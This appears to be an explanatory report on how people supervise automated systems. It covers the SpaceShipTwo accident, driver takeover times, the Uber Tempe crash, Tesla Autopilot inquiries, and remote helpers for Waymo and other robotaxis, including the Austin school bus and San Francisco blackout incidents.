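SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane that Scaled Composites built for Virgin Galactic to take tourists to the edge of space. Unlike most rockets, it relied on its pilots to fly it during the climb. To slow down safely on the way back, it raised its twin tail booms into a position called the feather. The pilots used two levers, one to unlock the tail and another to raise it. They unlocked it during the climb, at about 1.4 times the speed of sound, so that if the lock jammed they could shut down the engine before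 they flew high enough to need the feather.

On a test flight on 31 October 2014, the copilot, Michael Alsbury, unlocked the tail too early, at about Mach 0.8. Near the speed of sound, the air pushes the tail upward with more force than its actuators can resist. Neither pilot moved the second lever, but the tail rose anyway and the vehicle broke apart within seconds. Alsbury died, and the other pilot, Peter Siebold, parachuted down with serious injuries.

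The NTSB blamed Scaled Composites for failing to protect the vehicle against a single human error. The company had assumed that trained pilots would unlock the tail at the right time. Alsbury was working from memory and under time pressure, with vibration and acceleration that the simulator did not reproduce. The pilots also had to abandon the climb if the tail was still locked at Mach 1.8, so they had reason to worry about unlocking it late. Requiring two levers to move the tail did not protect against a slip, because at the speed when Alsbury unlocked it, pulling the first lever was enough to destroy the vehicle.

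Virgin Galactic added a device to the next SpaceShipTwo that prevents pilots from unlocking the tail during the dangerous part of the climb. If a pilot tried to unlock it too early once in 1,000 flights, and the device independently failed to stop this once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of losing the vehicle this way would fall from one in 1,000 flights to one in a million. The device could also jam and keep the tail locked when the pilots need to unlock it, but they would discover this at about Mach 1.4, while they could still shut down the engine and glide home.

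## Drivers who supervise an automated car

Drivers who take over from an automated car have usually not practised doing so, unlike SpaceShipTwo's pilots, who had rehearsed the climb in a simulator. Some drivers are looking at a phone when they need to act. This is misuse of a level 2 system, because the driver has to step in without being prompted. Drivers using a level 3 system may read or watch a film until the car signals them to take over.

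Level 2 drivers often get no warning of the most dangerous errors, because the software cannot warn them about a lorry it has failed to detect. Level 3 drivers get a warning, but may have no idea what the traffic around them is doing. Both must stay ready for a job that the machine nearly always does, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

### From the alert to stable control

Suppose a level 3 car on a motorway detects a crash ahead and sounds an alarm while the driver is looking at a phone. The driver has to notice the alarm, look up at the road, work out where the obstacle is and whether the next lane is free, and decide whether to brake or steer. They also have to get their hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedal before they can brake or swerve, and then make further corrections until the car is stable.

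Some of these steps overlap. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which moving the arms from another task to the wheel took longer than noticing and understanding the alert. Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, so it leaves out the last step, regaining stable control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) gives the common thresholds for that input as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10%.

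### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical study, a person sat in a driving simulator, often doing another task, until an alert or a hazard required them to take over. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 81 metres in 2.7 seconds, before the driver has regained good control. Braking at 8 metres per second squared then takes another 56 metres, for a total of 137 metres.

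Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experimental conditions. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it reflects how long they chose to take rather than how fast they could respond. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the influences on takeover time. Its baseline is an urgent takeover from a system at level 3 or higher. A sound alerts the driver, who is doing a visual task with nothing in their hands and does not need to consider other traffic.

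| Situation | Estimated average | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s | 65 m |
| Driver holds a device | 2.71 s | 81 m |
| Alert makes no sound | 2.66 s | 80 m |
| Alert also vibrates | 1.80 s | 54 m |
| Driver must consider other traffic | 2.58 s | 77 m |
| Situation is not urgent | 3.43 s | 103 m |
| Level 2 system | 1.62 s | 49 m |

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and the averages left out people who never responded. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. Two simulator experiments at Delft University of Technology, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) and *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), put each driver through nine takeovers. In the first, the driver did a memory task while the car drove at 100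 km/h. The car requested a takeover at a random moment 30 to 60 seconds into each automated drive, seven seconds before reaching a crash scene. Drivers who last took over a few minutes ago, as in these experiments, are much better prepared than commuters whose cars have driven flawlessly for months.

In real cars, average times from four manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, according to data that Liang and colleagues reviewed. The drivers were probably test drivers, whose job is to watch for trouble.

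Drivers who are slow to take over matter more than average ones. If a car doing 30 metres per second gives seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, the obstacle is 210 metres away. A driver who takes over in 2.7 seconds has 129 metres left, more than twice the distance needed to stop by braking hard, but one who needs six seconds has 30 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 74 km/h. Six seconds is well within the range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds recorded in an earlier experiment with no emergency.

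Longer warnings help up to a point. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that takeovers get worse again when the warning is much too long, partly because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. This would help a driver holding a tablet if the car can detect the tablet, but not if the hazard appears only three seconds ahead.

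### Takeovers on real roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using level 2 systems on ordinary roads. It focuses on 6,206 in which the driver kept to the lane or followed another car, leaving out turns, lane changes and stops at lights. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off.

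The danger often kept growing after the driver took over. Time to collision is the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed:

TTC = s/c

In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. If the gap is 40 metres and the closing speed is 10 metres per second, for example, the time to collision is four seconds. If the driver then brakes gently, reducing the closing speed to 9 metres per second over the next second, the gap shrinks to 30.5 metres and only 3.4 seconds remain. To gain time, the driver has to reduce the closing speed at a rate greater than the square of that speed divided by the gap, which is initially 2.5 metres per second squared in this example.

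These drivers were out of danger within five seconds in roughly three-quarters of cases, and the median case took about two seconds to resolve. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the one ahead faster than Wang and Zhou's model of human braking predicted, which suggests that many were correcting a system that braked too late. The car's factory system was driving in about two-thirds of the recordings, but all the drivers had installed openpilot, an add-on driving system, so they may be keener and more watchful than most.

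### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to supervise the car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

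| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | Continued at 71 km/h (44 mph) |
| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object | Continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Continued |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around it |
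| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. Two positions half a second apart would have shown that she was crossing the road, but after each reclassification the software had only one, so it treated her as stationary or predicted that she would follow her lane.

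Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for nothing. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert. When the second ended, the car would brake hard if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow gradually, even if braking hard would make the crash less severe.

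When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Police estimated that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in roughly 21 metres. Brakes take a fraction of a second to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at far less than the actual impact speed of 63 km/h (39 mph).

Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its emergency braking avoided the crash in 17. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo made the braking system and its simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the braking may have avoided fewer crashes in real conditions.

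Vasquez looked down toward the bottom of the centre console six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Vasquez had looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving. Vasquez told investigators that the car's tablet had needed attention, but the tablet recorded no interaction. A personal phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. Herzberg was in plain view about 107 metres away when the radar first detected her. An attentive driver who took 2.7 seconds to brake would have needed about 75 metres to stop.

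The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to protect against their complacency. The other factors it cited were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs. In 2017, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The car had a camera pointed at the operator, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

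Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Vasquez could have prevented the crash by watching the road. But Uber knew that its system would sometimes fail and left one person, with little oversight, to catch the failures. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car, removed the braking delay and left Volvo's safety systems on.

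### Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Uber's operators were employees with at least three weeks of training, whereas Tesla sells level 2 systems to the public. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, while Full Self-Driving (FSD) also changes lanes and responds to traffic lights. Tesla says both require a fully attentive driver.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's methods of keeping drivers engaged were too weak for a system that allowed them to do so much. This left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

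The agency examined 956 crashes, and InsideEVs reports that the agency looked for patterns in 467 of them. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports that in 78 crashes, drivers had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer in time to avoid the hazard. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in five seconds, which is enough distance for a driver with an average takeover time to stop. These figures show how supervision fails, but not how often, because nobody counted the crashes that drivers or Autopilot avoided.

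Tesla acknowledged in a recall filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient" in certain circumstances, according to NHTSA. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's warnings through a software update. Quartz reports that NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked, partly because cars with the update were still crashing.

Inquiries into FSD are still open, including one into glare, fog and dust that impair the cameras. NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system missed these conditions or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency upgraded this inquiry in March 2026 to cover 3.2 million cars. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that Tesla's own analysis found a newer version of the software might have affected three of the nine incidents,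 one of them fatal. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for more data (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). An inquiry at this stage typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, but NHTSA can close it without one.

A second inquiry, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). When a car runs a red light, the driver has very little time to intervene, because the car may seem about to stop until it enters the junction.

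In June 2026, NHTSA also began examining a Tesla Model 3 that crashed into a house in Texas and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told deputies a driver-assistance system was on. The driver's statement is weak evidence until investigators can check it against the car's data.

### Monitoring the driver

Cars mainly check whether a driver is paying attention by measuring the small forces that hands exert on the steering wheel or by using a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car usually shows a message, then sounds an alarm, and may eventually slow down or lock the driver out of the automated system.

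Drivers can defeat both. Some owners of older Teslas jammed an orange into the wheel to imitate a hand. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái* reports that others cover the cabin camera with a folded banknote or wear sunglasses. *ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı* reports that in September 2026 the US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi urged regulators to act after NBC News found 43 videos of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. The videos show that monitoring can fail badly, but not how often it does.

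Evidence on drivers who are not trying to cheat is mixed. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published a study of 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings. They learned to respond quickly, so the warnings rarely escalated. But the sensor registers a nudge of the wheel as attention, even if the driver then returns to the phone. This works less well with cameras, but a driver can still look at the road while thinking about something else.

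Even with a good camera, a warning can come too late for some drivers. If Uber's car had sounded an alarm whenever the operator looked away for three seconds, it would have gone off three seconds before the impact. An operator who braked hard 1.5 seconds after the alarm would have had about 29 metres left and could have stopped in 22. One who took 2.7 seconds would have started braking only 0.3 seconds before the impact. The alarm would probably have helped more by discouraging the earlier glances away from the road, of which there were 23 in the last three minutes.

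### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

A supervised car can be safer than an ordinary one even if its driver pays much less attention. Let r be the share of dangerous situations that the machine fails to handle, and p the chance that the supervising driver then fails too. If an unaided driver fails in a share q of dangerous situations, the supervised car is safer when

r × p < q

Suppose an unaided driver fails once in 1,000 dangerous situations. If a machine handles 99% of them and the driver supervising it fails in 5% of the rest, the two together fail once in 2,000. The car is then twice as safe, even though the driver is 50 times as likely to fail when needed. If the machine handles only 95%, they fail once in 400, which makes the car 2.5 times as dangerous. The machine can also create new dangers, such as by running a red light.

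Unaided drivers are often distracted too. Dingus and colleagues filmed more than 3,500 US drivers for *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (2016) and found them doing something distracting about half the time. A driver who is going to look at a phone anyway may well be safer in a car that stays in its lane and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. But the same features may encourage the driver to look at the phone for longer.

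Crash records could show whether supervised automation makes driving safer, but simple comparisons mislead. Suppose drivers crash once every four million miles on motorways and once every million miles elsewhere. If they used a system for all their motorway driving and nowhere else, it would appear four times as safe as driving without it, even if it did nothing. Tesla's published comparisons of miles per crash have this problem.

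The IIHS avoided some of this problem by comparing cars with and without partial automation. In 2024, it found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by emergency braking and similar features. Some Nissans with partial automation crashed less, but they also crashed less on slow roads where drivers seldom use it, so something else about those cars probably explains the difference. The study covered older and simpler systems than those now on sale. Newer ones may do better, but their makers have yet to show this with a fair comparison. Emergency braking has much stronger evidence behind it and does not require the driver to supervise anything.

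### The retreat from level 3

Level 3 automation could help if supervision is the weak point, but carmakers have found it hard to sell. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022 for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. According to Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, the system worked in the United States only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, and cost $2,500 a year.

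The updated S-Class and EQS arrived in 2026 without Drive Pilot. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that Jörg Burzer, Mercedes-Benz's technology chief, now concedes that the system came too early. BMW decided to drop its level 3 system from the updated 7 Series. Stellantis announced in February 2025 that its system was ready, but shelved it without putting it on sale, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

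S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) attributes level 3's slower growth to high costs, weak demand and slow regulation. The hardware cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000, and the manufacturer is liable while a level 3 system is driving. International rules now allow these systems to drive at up to 130 km/h, but each country has to adopt the rules, and few besides Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic have. The same companies are turning to more capable level 2 systems, which work in cities as well as on motorways and leave the driver responsible. These are easier to sell, but they again require the driver's constant attention.

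Higher speeds would make level 3 more useful but harder to build. During a ten-second warning, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, which is farther than many sensors can reliably identify an obstacle. The car therefore has to handle sudden hazards itself and request a takeover only for events it can predict, such as the end of the motorway. Mercedes-Benz is still developing a 130 km/h version, which has no release date. The company expects to sell private cars that need no driver under set conditions only after 2030.

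## Remote helpers for driverless cars

Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several US cities, with nobody at the wheel to take over. When a taxi's software is unsure what to do, it can request help from a person in a distant office. This remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a driverless taxi reaches a hotel entrance and finds cones and parked vans across its usual lane. It stops and sends images from its outside cameras, along with a question or a plan for getting past. Software passes the request to an available helper trained for that kind of question. The helper approves the plan or suggests another, such as changing lanes twice. The car compares the answer with what its sensors currently detect, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.

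This example combines accounts from Motional and Waymo, two of the seven companies that answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. A third, Aurora, runs driverless lorries. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a lorry that gets no answer should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, by itself. In its reply, Waymo describes a car that waited before taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

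Waymo's helpers wait in a pool for requests instead of watching a particular car, and they usually spend only seconds on each request. This spares them the long, dull watch that Uber's operator failed to keep in Tempe. But they see each scene for the first time when the request arrives, and have little time to understand it. Waymo's cars also send requests as an extra check when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

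### When the helper drives

Tesla, which has run a driverless taxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, goes further. It said in its reply that helpers may take direct control as a last resort, for example to move a car stuck in a bad spot. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

The speed limit matters because the helper sees the road late and the car receives each command late. If each direction takes a quarter of a second, a car travels this far before it can respond to something on the helper's screen, even if the helper reacts instantly:

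d = v × (0.25 + 0.25)

During a half-second delay, a car travels about 2.2 metres at 10 mph and 7.8 metres at 35 mph. Delay matters less when the remote helper is giving advice, because the car keeps watching for people and vehicles while it waits.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. But it has built a tool that comes close to it, which lets a helper move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering held at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

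### What the companies disclosed

About 70 Waymo helpers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. About half of the helpers work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. Only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex emergencies.

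*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares the seven companies. The delays below are one-way signal times and exclude the time a helper takes to think.

| Company | Where its helpers work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it |
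| Nuro | United States | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |

The report criticises Waymo for the longer delays caused by using helpers abroad, but an extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a helper takes several seconds to answer and the car handles collision avoidance itself. The report's concern about licences is stronger. Waymo's helpers in the Philippines hold local driving licences, not US ones. Waymo trains them on local US road rules, but a US licence would be independent evidence that they know those rules. This matters little when a helper checks whether a passenger has left the car, but much more when the helper must judge whether the car may legally proceed.

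All seven companies refused to disclose how often helpers intervene. Markey argues that the public needs this number to judge how autonomous the cars are. Waymo replies that the public would learn little from the raw number of requests, since its cars resolve most of them unaided. That is a good reason to also publish the number of requests in which the car needed the answer. Waymo also withheld details of any crashes or near misses in which its helpers played a part, calling them confidential, while Motional said it had had none.

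### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next.

Three cars overtook the bus. The Waymo car sent a helper the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed the bus, the helper, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same, but nobody crashed.

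Markey's office treats this as evidence against the companies' assurances that their cars will not follow dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist there. In Austin, though, the helper was answering a factual question that the car's software had not resolved. The lane ahead may well have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles alone would not have stopped the car.

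The report also raises the possibility that a slow connection or the lack of a US licence contributed. Neither seems likely, because the helper was in Michigan and the bus was standing still with its stop arms out. Investigators have not yet explained why the helper answered "No".

One remedy would be to keep the car stopped unless two helpers agree that the bus's signals are off. If each wrongly said so once in 100 times, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 times. In practice they would see the same images, so a poor view could mislead both. Even so, making the car wait a little longer for the bus would do far less harm than hitting a child.

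The mistake came after Waymo had already updated its cars to stop them passing school buses:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo put new driving software on most of its cars |
| 17 October | NHTSA opened an inquiry into cars passing school buses |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars |
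| 12 January 2026 | The helper in Michigan gave the wrong answer |
| 23 January | The NTSB opened its own investigation |
| 9 November | NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the recall had worked |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the original fault. The cars are supposed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the September update, some that had stopped for a school bus wrongly calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Correcting that fault would not prevent what happened in January, when the car waited until a person gave it the wrong answer.

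The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January the district had documented 23 violations and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine.

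Waymo points out that the Austin district used to record more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. That comparison is of little use unless we know how often human drivers and Waymo's cars each met a stopped bus. Five human drivers did, however, pass the stopped bus on 12 January.

The November inquiry covers 2,895 cars. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's statement that it had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true if the later violations happened mostly in the winter. NHTSA has not yet determined how many of those violations involved a helper's answer and how many involved only the software.

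### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote helper for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that the helpers fell behind, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

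Suppose 70 helpers take 30 seconds over each request. They can clear 140 requests a minute. Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips average about 40 a minute, so the helpers could handle three requests on every trip. If 300 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 160 a minute. After five minutes, 800 requests are waiting, and the next one will wait nearly six minutes.

In a regulatory filing, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. If each had only one request open at a time, the backlog could not exceed 829. But a car that got its answer would soon reach another dark signal and rejoin the queue. Clearing 300 requests a minute would take 150 helpers, many of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day.

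Requests began to rise well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended service at about 5:55. Nine minutes earlier, San Francisco's mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services at least three times, once delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes.

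Waymo at first kept the number of stoppages confidential, then disclosed it in the filing. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that they could not end without outside help. SFCTA describes this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but if only 829 cars were there, that figure is wrong and some cars must have stopped more than once. Some of the stops also had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

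CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a different explanation, that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed. A poor connection may have contributed, but Waymo's account of a surge in requests fits better with the service coping for hours before 5 p.m. It also fits the company's testimony, reported in the same article, that about 70 helpers were overwhelmed.

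In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that the company may also have sorted and assigned requests badly, which can create longer delays than a shortage of helpers alone would. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so it may have been necessary to free particular cars first. A car blocking a fire engine should also go to the front of the queue. Smith writes that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at SAE level 3 instead of level 4.

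Waymo mainly tries to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. In the example above, the helpers would keep up if the cars sent 53% fewer requests. Reducing requests is probably more practical than keeping 80 extra helpers on duty, but it works only for emergencies that Waymo has anticipated.

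Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies autonomous vehicles, wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads and cut the cars off from their remote helpers at the same time. The cars would then have to get out of the way without advice.

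Waymo's cars were again involved in gridlock during San Francisco's celebrations on 4 July 2026. The mayor asked California for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported a proposal for federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

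### How often driverless cars crash

A delayed ambulance does not appear in crash statistics, and neither does an illegal pass that hits nobody. On crashes themselves, Waymo's record is much better than that of human drivers. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo publishes these comparisons with human drivers in the same cities:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
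|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo must report even minor crashes to NHTSA, while the human figures come from police records. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of crashes that people don't report to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

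The strongest independent check comes from the IIHS, the insurers' institute that found little benefit from partial automation. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies filed from July 2021 to December 2024. For each crash, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. They used this test to exclude many trivial bumps.

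The three researchers counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars also ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often. The judgements were subjective, but at least two of the researchers had to agree on each case, or all three settled it in discussion. Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had missed about 140 reportable crashes.

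The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that differences in what people report to the police may explain San Francisco's figure. Teoh and colleagues also used human crash rates for whole urban areas, which would bias the comparison against Waymo if its cars spend more time on the busiest streets. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, too few for a reliable comparison.

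Comparing insurance claims avoids having to decide which crashes people would have reported. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower for Waymo than for human drivers overall, and 90% lower than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features. Newer cars therefore do not explain most of Waymo's advantage.

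The average human driver is a sensible standard for judging whether robotaxis make the roads safer, because robotaxis replace trips by all sorts of drivers. Critics argue that this standard is too low, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

A second criticism, reported by Quartz (2026), is that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped, and that catastrophic crashes are too rare to measure well. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles on such roads, they would have had about three in the distance Waymo has driven. A count that small can easily change by chance, so the evidence on deaths is much weaker than the evidence on injuries.

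The results also cannot support claims about driverless cars in general. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that calculating a crash rate requires an operator's mileage, which restricts such studies to companies that publish it. Waymo was the only such company in the IIHS study. Crash reports alone cannot show whether Tesla's taxis are safer or more dangerous.

Waymo's crash rates reflect its cars and remote helpers working together. The helpers do not make split-second decisions to avoid collisions, so they probably prevent few crashes directly. But a car that stops for advice at a confusing junction may avoid a crash it would have had by driving on. Outsiders do not know how often this happens, so they cannot tell how much of Waymo's safety record depends on its helpers.

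## What skilled pilots and drivers add

Waymo's remote helpers contribute judgement without touching the controls. A pilot in the cockpit may contribute five skills: flying by hand, noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing the cause, improvising when no procedure fits, and checking a colleague's work. A person can be good at one and poor at another, and machines already do some of these better than people, so each skill needs separate evidence of what people add.

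### Hand skill and the thinking behind it

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising instrument failures.

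Hand skill therefore seems to last better than the thinking skills needed to fly, which supports Bainbridge's claim that thinking skills decline more than her claim that hand skills do. Pilots whose minds wandered while the automation flew also tended to do worse at the mental tasks. Keeping pilots busy following the flight might help, but the study cannot show that mind-wandering caused the worse performance. Nobody had tested the 16 pilots before they came to rely on automation.

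Skill doesn't guarantee safety in cars. In *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers* (1974), Williams and O'Neill compared the road records of licensed racing drivers in three US states with those of similar drivers who did not race. The racing drivers had more crashes and speeding violations. People who race may like driving fast, so their skill probably didn't cause the crashes, but it didn't make up for how they chose to drive.

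### What 157,000 interventions mean

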